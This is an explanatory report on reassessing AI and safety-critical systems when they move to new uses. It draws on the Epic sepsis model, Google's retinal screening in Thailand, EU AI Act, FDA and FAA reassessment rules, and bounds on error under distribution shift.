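Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the record every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 used the same fixed weights at every hospital. Its usefulness therefore depended on hospitals having similar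 patients and recording their care in similar ways.

Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital system tested Epic's sepsis model on their own patients in *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021). They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with the patients' later diagnoses, ignoring scores from after sepsis had begun. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

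The researchers also tested the model at an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 per cent). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent), and only 12 per cent of these alerts were correct. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. The study doesn't show that anyone died because of the model, since doctors could and did recognise sepsis without it. It does show that the model raised many false alarms and missed far more cases than its users had reason to expect.

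Some hospitals besides Michigan also had poor results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One later evaluation, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), covered two county emergency departments.

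Different patients explain only part of the gap. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model came close to having the answer among its inputs. Epic's tests also used a definition of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) give both as possible reasons why Epic's results differed from those of outsiders, along with the model's limited ability to work in new places. Some of Epic's original figures may therefore have been too high even for the hospitals they came from.

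In 2022 Epic released version 2, which uses a different type of model (an ensemble of decision trees) and a clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues followed its introduction at four US health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits. Version 1 kept running silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Epic itself reported 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, which this time agrees fairly well with the outside test.

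The sites still differed a lot, even though all four had trained the model on their own data. For the table, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
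| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row is calculated from the others. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, so detecting 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent means detecting 42 per cent of the total. A buyer who read only "60 per cent sensitivity" would overestimate the share of sepsis cases the model detects at a hospital with a slow laboratory.

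The thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer cases than it did with 14. The model seems to work better for patients who arrive with sepsis than for those who develop it in hospital, who are more common at large referral hospitals. Even with version 2, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues measured predictions rather than deaths, so their study can't show whether the alerts save lives. They also note that the alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate.

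A hospital could have discovered the problem with version 1 by running the model on its own patients before switching on the alerts. At Michigan, which had about 240 sepsis cases a month, one month would have been enough to show that the model missed most of them. With 200 cases, a measured sensitivity of 33 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using version 1.

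### Google's eye-screening program in Thailand

Google had developed a program that detected diabetic retinopathy about as well as specialists did in tests on stored images of the retina. In Thailand, nurses at local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. The program was meant to give a result in minutes. Beede and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google, interviewed and observed staff at eleven Thai clinics to find out how the program fitted into their work. Their paper, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), describes problems that the accuracy tests could not have shown.

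In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 images through the program, and it rejected 393 of them (21 per cent) as too poor to grade. Rejecting blurred images is a sensible safety feature, because grades based on them would be unreliable. But the designers had developed the program with good images, which many clinics could not produce consistently. Most had no room they could fully darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dark or blurred.

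Nurses at the clinics had to screen many patients in a few hours and had little time to retake pictures the program rejected. Under the original protocol, a patient whose image was rejected had to see an eye specialist, often at another hospital on another day, which for some meant a long journey and lost wages. Nurses were frustrated when the program rejected images in which they saw no sign of disease, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

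The program also ran on a distant server, so it needed an internet connection. Uploading an image took 60 to 90 seconds at some clinics, and a queue formed. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the staff screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

The harm was therefore delay and unnecessary travel. In response, the researchers changed the protocol so that specialists first reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's records, and referred only patients who needed an examination. The study relied on interviews and observation at a few clinics, so the 21 per cent is not a reliable general rate for such programs. It is also a share of images, and the share of patients without a result may have been different.

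A sensitivity requirement cannot reveal this kind of failure if the test counts only images that the program accepts. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of the disease in accepted images but rejects 21 per cent of images, at the same rate with or without disease. By itself, it then detects only 71 per cent of all the disease. The criteria for such a program should include a minimum share of usable results, as the maker of IDx-DR did when it set a target for its newly trained operators. The test must also take place in the clinic's own room, with its own nurses, camera and internet connection. A trial of 50 photographs in Thailand would probably have produced about ten rejections, enough to reveal the problem before any clinic depended on the program.

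### Four kinds of broken assumption

| What changed | Case | Assumption that failed | Damage | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs went out of range | Ariane 5 | Horizontal velocity stays low while the alignment software runs | Rocket and payload destroyed | Run the real equipment with the new trajectory |
| Consequences changed | Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots can easily correct an unintended activation | 346 deaths | Repeat the hazard assessment and simulator test with the new limit |
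| Population changed | Epic sepsis model | One set of weights suits every hospital | Missed cases and many false alarms | Run the model silently on the hospital's own patients |
| Surroundings changed | Google's eye screening | Clinics have dark rooms, spare time and fast internet | Delays and unnecessary travel | Try the program in the clinic before launch |

The categories overlap. The 737 MAX also had a faulty input, and the Epic model had flaws that would have mattered even if the population had not changed. Someone who moves a system to a new use should therefore check all four categories, even after finding a problem with the first. The cases also can't show how often reuse goes wrong, because they are well known for having gone wrong. Plenty of reused software works and never prompts an inquiry.

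The four kinds of change differ in how easily a machine can detect them. Software can compare each input with a permitted range, and statistical monitoring can reveal many changes in the population. Changes in the surroundings may show up as rejected images or lost connections, but somebody usually has to visit the site to find the cause. A change in the consequences of an error may leave no trace in the data, as when a hospital moves a face-recognition terminal from its canteen to its drug storeroom.

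Suppose the hospital then wants another of these terminals for a drug cabinet in its ambulance garage. When the garage door is open, low sun may produce images that the software can't handle. A false refusal could delay an ambulance on its way to an emergency. The original test did not include paramedics in helmets, who are now the users. And if the terminal checks badges over the hospital's network, somebody has to find out whether the signal reaches the garage.

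## Decide whether a new use needs a fresh assessment

The hospital that wants a face-recognition terminal for its ambulance garage already has test results for the same model from its drug storeroom. Repeating every test would waste money, but without new tests, paramedics would have a terminal that nobody has tried in low sun. Lawmakers have faced the same choice with medical devices, aircraft, driverless vehicles and AI, and their rules differ in what triggers a new assessment and who decides whether one is needed.

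### The EU AI Act

A high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" is treated as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. In the amended text compiled by Osborne Clarke, the term means a change after market entry that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The recital is also stricter than the definition, since it includes changes that only "may affect" compliance.

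*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the idea of substantial modification to the Commission's "Blue Guide" on product rules. Under the guide's rule of thumb, a modification is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so requires new protective measures.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

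- The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs, but still only for outside applicants.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly.

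Whether a new use needs a fresh assessment depends largely on what the first one covered. A provider can therefore avoid later assessments by defining the first one broadly, which is reasonable if the provider tests the wider range. A certifier should refuse to certify a system for a purpose such as "ranking candidates for any position" if the evidence covers only cashier jobs.

The party that changes a system must initially judge whether the change is substantial, and the authorities may disagree. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A change of purpose can be enough without any technical change, so a company that builds a recruiting tool on an unmodified general-purpose chatbot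 becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The wording is less clear when a deployer puts an unaltered high-risk system to another high-risk use. The Act's definition of a substantial modification begins with "a change to an AI system", and the Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends. The deployer could argue that it has changed nothing and has at most misused the system. The recital supports the opposite view, because it calls for a new assessment whenever the intended purpose changes. Winning this argument would help the deployer little, because the Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use.

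Official guidance may settle some of these questions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96*, the Commission must issue guidelines on applying the Act in practice, including on substantial modification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mention separate guidelines on Article 25, which the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) expected in the second or third quarter of 2026. Anyone with a borderline case should check the latest guidelines, though they don't bind the EU's Court of Justice. The duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how authorities enforce the test.

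### Medical devices in the United States

Under the US rule, 21 CFR 807.81, the maker of a device that the FDA has already cleared must submit a new application before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a "major change or modification in the intended use". The maker first decides whether a change meets this test and records its reasons, which the FDA can later reject. A maker would need a new application to sell its retinopathy program for detecting glaucoma too, but not to correct a spelling mistake in a menu.

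FDA guidance from 2017 also generally exempts software changes that only strengthen cybersecurity or only restore the device to its cleared specification. These exemptions let makers fix some faults quickly.

This rule doesn't bind the hospital, because US law leaves doctors free to use a legally marketed device for conditions other than those it is marketed for. A radiologist may therefore run software meant for routine screening on a woman who has found a lump, without anyone having to file anything. The maker would need permission to advertise that use, but the patient faces the same risk whether or not it is advertised.

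### Aviation's changed product rule

When a company modifies a certified aircraft, 14 CFR 21.101 determines which edition of the safety rules applies. Changes that are not significant may follow older rules, usually those the original aircraft met. For a significant change, the company must normally meet the latest rules in every area the change affects, but unaffected parts can stay under the old rules. If a change is so extensive that the authority would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again, the company needs a new type certificate, which is the approval for the whole design.

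The FAA, not the company, decides whether a change is significant. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction are not retained, or if the assumptions behind the certification no longer hold. Suppose a company wants one pilot to fly an aircraft certified for two. The original certification assumed that a second person could take over, so the change is significant even if the wings and engines stay the same. Replacing a radio with a newer one that does the same job would not normally be significant.

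The FAA must also consider each change together with all earlier relevant ones, which prevents a company from dividing a large change into small ones. The rule still depends on people recognising that an assumption has failed, which did not happen with the 737 MAX.

### Driverless vehicles in Germany and California

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires separate approvals for the vehicle and the roads it uses. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle and its driving function for the whole country. The operator then needs the responsible state authority to approve each "defined operating area", a specified set of public roads. If a town wants to extend an approved shuttle route to the next village, the new roads need approval, but the vehicle doesn't have to repeat its national tests. Running more journeys on the approved roads doesn't enlarge the operating area.

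California's Department of Motor Vehicles gives companies permits that cover the areas and conditions in which their vehicles may drive. A company must get its permit amended before going beyond them. For example, a company with a permit for Los Angeles would need an amendment to drive in a snowy mountain town, but not just to make more trips on streets the permit already covers. A separate state commission regulates paid passenger services.

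| Rule | What triggers new work | Who decides | New assessment | No new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | Whoever makes the change, subject to the authorities | A hiring tool also judges promotions, using new data and video | The model is retrained as the first assessment planned |
| US medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | The maker, subject to the FDA | A retinopathy program is sold for glaucoma | A menu gets a spelling correction |
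| Aviation | A significant change, for example one that invalidates the certification's assumptions | The FAA | One pilot replaces two | A newer radio does the same job |
| Germany | Roads outside the approved area | The state's authority | A shuttle route reaches another village | The shuttle runs more often |
| California | Areas or conditions outside the permit | The Department of Motor Vehicles | A city taxi service adds a snowy town | The service makes more trips in the same area |

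For aviation, "new assessment" means that the latest rules apply to the areas affected. Even a minor change needs some form of approval.

The EU and US rules rely on a company to report a change, even though it would save money by deciding that nothing important has changed. Germany approves vehicles for a specific area, and a breach of that limit is much harder to overlook because anyone can see that a vehicle is in the wrong town. The drawback is that an operator needs approval even for a new area almost identical to the old one. Germany's approach also works only for uses that have a location, so it would not detect a personnel department that starts using its hiring software to choose whom to dismiss.

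### Six questions, in order

The following questions combine the legal tests. A certifier should compare the new use with the use originally assessed, not with the most recent version of that use, so that the comparison includes all the small changes made since the assessment.

| Question | No new work | Targeted reassessment | Full reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the purpose changed? | Same decision, same role for the output | Same decision for a wider range of cases | A different decision |
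| 2. Have the people affected changed? | Same groups in similar proportions | Different proportions, or a new group to which the old criteria apply | A group with hazards that nobody has analysed |
| 3. Have the inputs or surroundings changed? | Within the tested limits | A few identifiable conditions are new | Many conditions are new and affect each other |
| 4. Is an error more harmful? | No | The same kind of harm, but worse or harder to reverse | A new kind of serious harm |
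| 5. Can a human still intervene? | Same skills, time and authority | Less time, or less experienced staff | Nobody can intervene in time |
| 6. Has the scale grown? | Within the volume assumed | More uses that can fail independently | Many uses can fail together |

The purpose comes first because the pass-or-fail criteria depend on it. If the system now informs a different decision, even an excellent test result may measure the wrong thing. If the answer to any question is "full", the new use needs a full assessment, but the certifier should still answer the other questions because they show what that assessment has to cover. "No new work" means no new tests, but the certifier should still record the answers and the reasons for them.

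A targeted reassessment repeats only the parts of the safety case that the change affects. But if several things change, they may need to be tested together. For the garage terminal, a paramedic's helmet and low sun are both new, so the hospital should test paramedics wearing helmets in low sun. Separate tests of helmets indoors and bare heads in sunlight could miss the shadow a helmet casts across the eyes.

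Scale alone can change the requirement, although none of the legal triggers above mentions it directly. The storeroom terminal's limit of one false acceptance in 500 was based on 50 attempts by strangers a year. If the hospital installs 20 such terminals with the same traffic and still tolerates only one unauthorised entry in ten years for the whole site, the limit falls to one in 10,000. A test with no false acceptances would then need about 30,000 attempts, instead of 1,500, to show that the terminals meet the limit. The hospital might reasonably tolerate more entries across 20 doors, but it should make that decision openly.

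The answers determine how much safety work is sensible, which may be more or less than the law requires. Schnurr notes that even after a substantial modification, the Blue Guide doesn't require a maker to repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't change, so a legally new system may need only a few new tests. A use may also need testing that no law requires.

### A scan classifier moves to a similar hospital

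Suppose a program flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist looks at those images first. A second hospital buys the same version for the same purpose, and its patients are similar, so the first two questions require no new work.

The two hospitals differ on the third. Portable machines, which staff use at the bedside of very sick patients, produce 30 per cent of the images at the second hospital and 10 per cent at the first. If the original test didn't report results for portable images separately, the second hospital should test the system on them. If the requirement is a sensitivity above 75 per cent, about 70 portable images that show a collapsed lung would be enough for a first check, as for IDx-DR. The hospital can probably find these images in its archive, so the test may take days rather than months.

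A missed case can do the same kind of harm at both hospitals, but the fifth question matters. At the first hospital, a radiologist reads every image within an hour, flagged or not, while at the second, nobody reads unflagged images between ten at night and seven in the morning. If the program misses a collapsed lung there, the patient might wait nine hours before anyone reads the image. The hospital could set a stricter limit on misses or have a doctor look at every night-time image. Having a doctor look is probably quicker and doesn't depend on the software.

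This is a targeted reassessment. If the provider's instructions allow portable machines, neither the EU rule nor the US rule would require a new assessment, because the program and its purpose are unchanged, so the hospital itself would have to notice the night-shift use.

### A hiring tool chooses people to dismiss

A retailer has used a hiring tool to rank applicants for three years. It now has to cut 40 of its 400 jobs, and a manager suggests ranking the staff with the same tool and dismissing the 40 with the lowest scores. The tool would be used for a different decision, which is enough under the first question to require a full reassessment.

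The old evidence is weak support for the retailer's new use. Suppose the tool ranked 1,000 applicants, the retailer interviewed the top 100, and it hired 50 of them. The retailer can check how those 50 turned out, but it never saw any of the other 950 applicants do the job. The tool may be good at separating promising applicants from unsuitable ones and still be useless at ranking people who were all good enough to hire.

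The other questions show what the new assessment has to include. Attendance records would make a worker who was absent for cancer treatment look unreliable. A wrongful dismissal also does more harm than a wrongful rejection, because the employee loses an income and perhaps a home rather than one opportunity. Human review changes too, because a recruiter who doubts the ranking can invite one more applicant, but a manager with a target of 40 dismissals can spare one person only by choosing another.

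In the EU, recruitment and dismissal fall under different entries on the list of high-risk uses. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* places tools that affect termination under point 4(b), along with those for pay, promotion and monitoring. Schnurr thinks we can assume that a move from one listed use to another is substantial. The retailer would then become the provider and have to carry out its own conformity assessment, without a notified body. It would also have few harmonised standards to use in that assessment. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of those for high-risk AI had appeared, and it concerns the provider's quality management.

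The retailer could reasonably conclude that the assessment costs more than the tool is worth for a single round of redundancies. In that case it should make the decisions without the tool.

### A driving system moves to a city with snow

A company runs driverless taxis in a warm city and wants to start in one with snowy winters. The purpose and the passengers are much the same. Snow, however, hides lane markings, covers sensors and narrows the road, and pedestrians may walk in the street because nobody has cleared the pavement. It also changes what the car can do after it has recognised a danger. The braking distance is

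d = v² ÷ (2 × μ × g)

where v is the speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, a car stops in about 14 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and in about 49 metres on packed snow (μ = 0.2). To stop within 14 metres on snow, it could drive no faster than about 27 km/h. A perception system that performs equally well in both cities could therefore still hit someone in the second.

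Driving in snow needs a full reassessment because many conditions have changed and they affect each other. Miles recorded without snow are still some evidence of how the car handles traffic lights and cyclists, but not of whether it can detect a child behind a snowbank.

The company could instead stop the service whenever it snows. The driving conditions would then stay close to the tested ones, and a targeted reassessment could concentrate on the new streets and the stopping procedure. The company would have to show that it detects snow early enough, even when the forecast misses a sudden shower, and that the cars can find a safe place to stop. The number of cars also matters, because one parked taxi is a nuisance, but 300 taxis stopping within ten minutes may block ambulances all over the city.

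The AI Act would add little here, since vehicles mostly fall under their own sector's law. In Germany the company would need approval for the new area whether or not it snows there, and in California it would need an amended permit.

### Triggers that are too strict or too loose

A strict trigger for reassessment protects people from untested uses but can also delay their access to useful systems. Suppose a clinic wants to use a retinal program that has worked well elsewhere. Each month the clinic sees 200 people with diabetes, of whom 48 have the retinal disease. With a sensitivity of 87 per cent, the program would find about 42 of those cases. If nobody else examines these patients, each month of delay leaves those 42 treatable cases undiscovered. If specialists would otherwise find 73 per cent of the cases, or 35, a month's delay means only about seven more are missed.

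Now suppose the program works badly with the clinic's camera and finds only 60 per cent of cases, or 29 a month. That is six fewer than the specialists would find, but 29 more than if nobody examined these patients. How strict the trigger for a fresh assessment should be therefore depends both on how severe an error would be and on what people would get while the assessment is done.

Strict triggers can also make a product less safe. If every update requires a full assessment, a provider may leave a known fault alone or save up repairs for a yearly release. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the definition of a substantial modification for this reason. The think tank CERRE published Schnurr's paper in a series that members including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to. Such companies would save money under a lenient rule, but the argument is still good, particularly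 for repairs. Scherer proposed a faster track for certified systems in new settings to address the same problem.

Testing an updated system can trigger the rules. Schnurr points out that if a provider sends some real users to the new version to compare it with the old one, an authority could treat this as research or as the release of a modified system. The Act's exemption for research and testing excludes tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems can be tested in those conditions under a separate procedure, which requires a testing plan, registration, oversight by an authority and participants' informed consent. A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by first trying a program on archived images.

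Loose triggers fail less visibly. The retailer's smaller changes (more kinds of jobs, then a lower cut-off, then a new underlying model) might each pass as routine, but together they may leave a tool that has little in common with the one the provider assessed. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether several minor updates have together become substantial, while acknowledging the extra burden. The FAA considers earlier changes, which shows that regulators can work with such a rule, and a yearly review against the six questions would add little work.

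It makes sense to set strict triggers for reassessment when a system's purpose changes, when it could cause new kinds of serious harm, or when human control is removed. The triggers can be looser for changes that a provider can quickly test and reverse. They would then be strictest where monitoring is least likely to reveal a mistake in time.

### Who notices when a use drifts

All these tests assume that somebody knows there is a new use. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and some then ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically, although they still rank the candidates themselves. At a university, teachers use a similar assistant to draft exam questions and then to produce model answers, which they use when marking students' work by hand. Nobody has decided to buy software for hiring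 or marking, but the assistant may already be influencing both.

Schnurr considers it unclear when such help becomes a high-risk use. Counting every summary as high-risk use would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems. But a manager who reads only the assistant's comparison table instead of the CVs has let the assistant make part of the decision. One practical sign of this is that the manager could not reach and defend the same decision without the output, in which case the company should treat the assistant as part of its hiring process.

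Drift can also start with a system whose own use never changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital buys four systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. System D uses C's output to help manage beds. The provider of A then recalibrates it on newer data, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

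Suppose System A used to rate 100 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates only 70 as high-risk. The other 30 get looser alarm thresholds on the ward, although nobody has changed System C. A's provider may not know that C exists, and C's provider doesn't know that C's input has changed. Only the hospital knows how the four systems are connected, so it should test the combination before it accepts an update to any of them.

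The Act divides the formal duties between the two firms. The provider must run a post-market monitoring system to collect and review experience from the system's use. The deployer of a high-risk system must monitor its operation according to the instructions and inform the provider of risks and serious incidents. Both must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the context in which they use it. But Schnurr finds no direct requirement that a company modifying a system tell the original provider. Providers that sell online access to many customers may be unable to see how each one uses the system.

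Once a deployer has become the provider of a changed system, the original provider no longer has a provider's responsibilities for that system. The amended Article 25 still requires the original provider to cooperate. Since July 2026, the article has specified that this includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Trade secrets remain protected. The retailer could therefore ask the vendor of its hiring tool whether the vendor has ever tested how the tool ranks existing staff.

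This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The exemption seems to fit a general-purpose assistant but not a hiring tool, which is already high-risk. Schnurr also notes that component suppliers have a separate duty, without this exemption, to agree in writing on the help they will give.

A provider can't avoid responsibility for high-risk uses just by banning them in its terms of service. According to the draft guidelines, a system counts as intended for those uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude them. A ban is not enough, for example, if the sales material shows a recruiter using the system to sort CVs. The provider therefore has a reason to check its own advertising, but doing so won't show how a particular customer is using the system.

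The deployer should have the main responsibility for noticing drift, because it can see who uses the output and for what. The provider can help with technical signals and built-in limits, such as blocking employee records in a tool meant for applicants.

| Sign of a new use | Who is likely to see it first |
|---|---|
| A different department asks for accounts | The deployer, or the provider if it issues them |
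| Users add new types of data | Whoever runs the servers |
| Another program starts to use the output | The deployer |
| Reviewers almost never overrule the system any more | The deployer |
| The number of requests rises sharply | Both |

None of these signs proves that the purpose has changed. If reviewers used to overrule 10 per cent of recommendations and now overrule 1 per cent, the system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The deployer can find out which by slipping in cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

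The contract should fill the gap that the Act leaves. It could require the deployer to keep a list of approved uses, name a person who can stop any use not on the list, and tell the provider before adding a use to it. The provider would announce updates early enough for the deployer to test them, and say which approved uses they might affect. For the hiring tool, the person who can stop a use should not be the manager who has to find 40 jobs to cut.

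## Work out which earlier evidence counts in the new domain

When a new use calls for a targeted reassessment, somebody has to go through the old test results and decide which still apply. Makers of cars and aircraft have long experience of this because they often put existing parts into new products. They list the assumptions behind a part's original assessment, check each one in the new setting, and redo any work that relied on an assumption that no longer holds.

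### Reused parts in cars and aircraft

A supplier of car parts often doesn't know which vehicles a part will end up in. The car standard ISO 26262 lets the supplier develop the part anyway, as a "safety element out of context". Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the supplier first assumes what the rest of the vehicle will be like and which safety requirements the part must meet, then develops and tests the part on that basis. The buyer gets a safety manual, which ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* defines as a description of the constraints on using the part and the work its user still has to do. The chipmaker Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, calls the conditions "assumptions of use" and requires that all of them be verified.

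Šljivo and colleagues propose writing each piece of evidence as a contract, in which a guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. For a test, the guarantee is the result and the assumptions are the test conditions. The contract for the hospital's storeroom terminal might guarantee that it accepts at most one stranger in 500, assuming corridor lighting, a fixed mounting height and one badge per attempt. The lighting assumption fails in the ambulance garage. The hospital can make it hold again by changing the surroundings, for example by building a screen that keeps low sun off the terminal. It can also repeat the test in sunlight, or modify or replace the terminal. If it modifies the terminal, it has to reassess all the contracts.

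Aviation has a similar system for software. Under the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the agency still listed as active in August 2025, a developer claims full, partial or no credit for each objective of the aviation software standard. Full credit is available only if the existing data completely satisfy the objective and every assumption holds. For example, the developer may have assumed that users will keep the same compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. A user who changes the compiler loses the credit for the objectives that depend on it.

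The new user must always do some of the work, such as testing the software on the new hardware and checking that it has enough memory and time. The developer must keep a list of everyone who uses the component and share problem reports with them. The FAA emphasises in its acceptance letter that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

The system has worked in practice. Rockwell Collins first used, in prototype radios, a program that digitises and compresses speech, then reused it in a new aircraft radio. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reports that the FAA accepted the program as a reusable component and the new radio was certified on a Boeing 737 in October 2004.

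Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), older software that wasn't designed for reuse may keep its original approval if it is unmodified, has not caused safety problems in earlier installations, and was developed to a standard strict enough for the harm that a failure could cause in the new one. A modification requires an analysis of what the change affects and what has to be verified again.

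Asking these two questions would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, because the alignment software had a clean record and nobody had modified it. The software failed because an assumption about horizontal velocity no longer held. The list of assumptions is therefore the most important part of the method, and for a learned model it is also the hardest part to write.

### Why learned models fit these rules poorly

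A programmer who converts a number to a 16-bit format can state the largest value the code will handle. The developer of a neural network can't read its limits from the code, because the network may depend on details that nobody chose, such as how a particular camera sharpens images. Schweighofer and colleagues mention that when other researchers compiled new test images by following the original collection procedure for a well-known data set, leading models still performed worse on them than on the originals. If people who try to reproduce the old conditions can't fully do so, a list of assumptions for a move to another hospital will probably be incomplete too.

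Another difficulty is working out what a change to machine learning software affects. In conventional software, engineers can do this by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. The FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a presentation on certifying AI for air traffic management, notes that this tracing is hard for machine learning, where the behaviour comes from data. It concludes that the criteria for reused AI software may have to differ from those for ordinary software. The proposed framework has a separate route for AI certified in one system and now meant for another. Applicants compare the new use with the old one, keep the documents that still apply and supply new ones for the gaps. The first version covers only uses with a low safety risk.

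The guarantees also differ. A conventional part can often be guaranteed to behave the same way for every permitted input, but a model's accuracy is an average over a particular mix of cases. If the mix changes, the average can fall below the requirement even when every input is within the permitted limits. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions rather than such limits on performance, and ISO (2024) has published a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which is already due for revision. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) argues that a neural network needs to be evaluated in its application as well as on its own. A certifier can still use the method of contracts, but has to add the mix of cases to the assumptions and test for unlisted dependencies.

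### How much a new mix of cases can change the error rate

Suppose a program gets 3 per cent of cases wrong in its old setting. In the new one, each kind of case still has the same right answer, but some kinds have become more common and others rarer. Let p(x) be the old share of cases of kind x, q(x) the new share, and e(x) the program's error rate on that kind. Since the program is unchanged, so is e(x), and

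new error − old error = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) × e(x)

This difference is largest if the program is always wrong about the kinds of case that have become more common and always right about the others. It then equals the total share that those kinds have gained, which is called the total-variation distance between the two mixes:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The new error is therefore at most the old error plus TV. With an old error of 3 per cent and a TV of 0.10, it can be as high as 13 per cent. For example, a scratch detector might be wrong about all parts with metallic paint and right about all others. If 3 per cent of the parts had metallic paint in the old factory and 13 per cent have it in the new one, its error rises to 13 per cent.

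Mathematicians state the result for the expected absolute error, which for yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0 is the share of wrong answers. Some papers leave out the ½, which doubles the distance, so anyone who takes a figure from a paper should check how it defines the distance.

The bound is useful for small shifts but soon becomes too loose as they grow. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives an example in which the old cases are spread evenly over a range and the new ones come only from one half of it. The distance is 0.5, so for a program with an error of 3 per cent, the bound on the new error is 53 per cent. But no kind of case has become more than twice as common, so the error can at most double, to 6 per cent. If a new camera's images all differ at least slightly from anything the old camera could produce, the distance is 1 and the bound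 exceeds 100 per cent, even if the program works as well as before.

The bound also does not apply when the right answers change. Suppose a health service that used to refer only people with more than mild retinopathy decides to refer mild cases as well. The patients and their images are the same, so the distance is zero. But a program that correctly ignored mild disease is now wrong about all the mild cases, and if they make up 10 per cent of patients, its error rises from 3 to 13 per cent.

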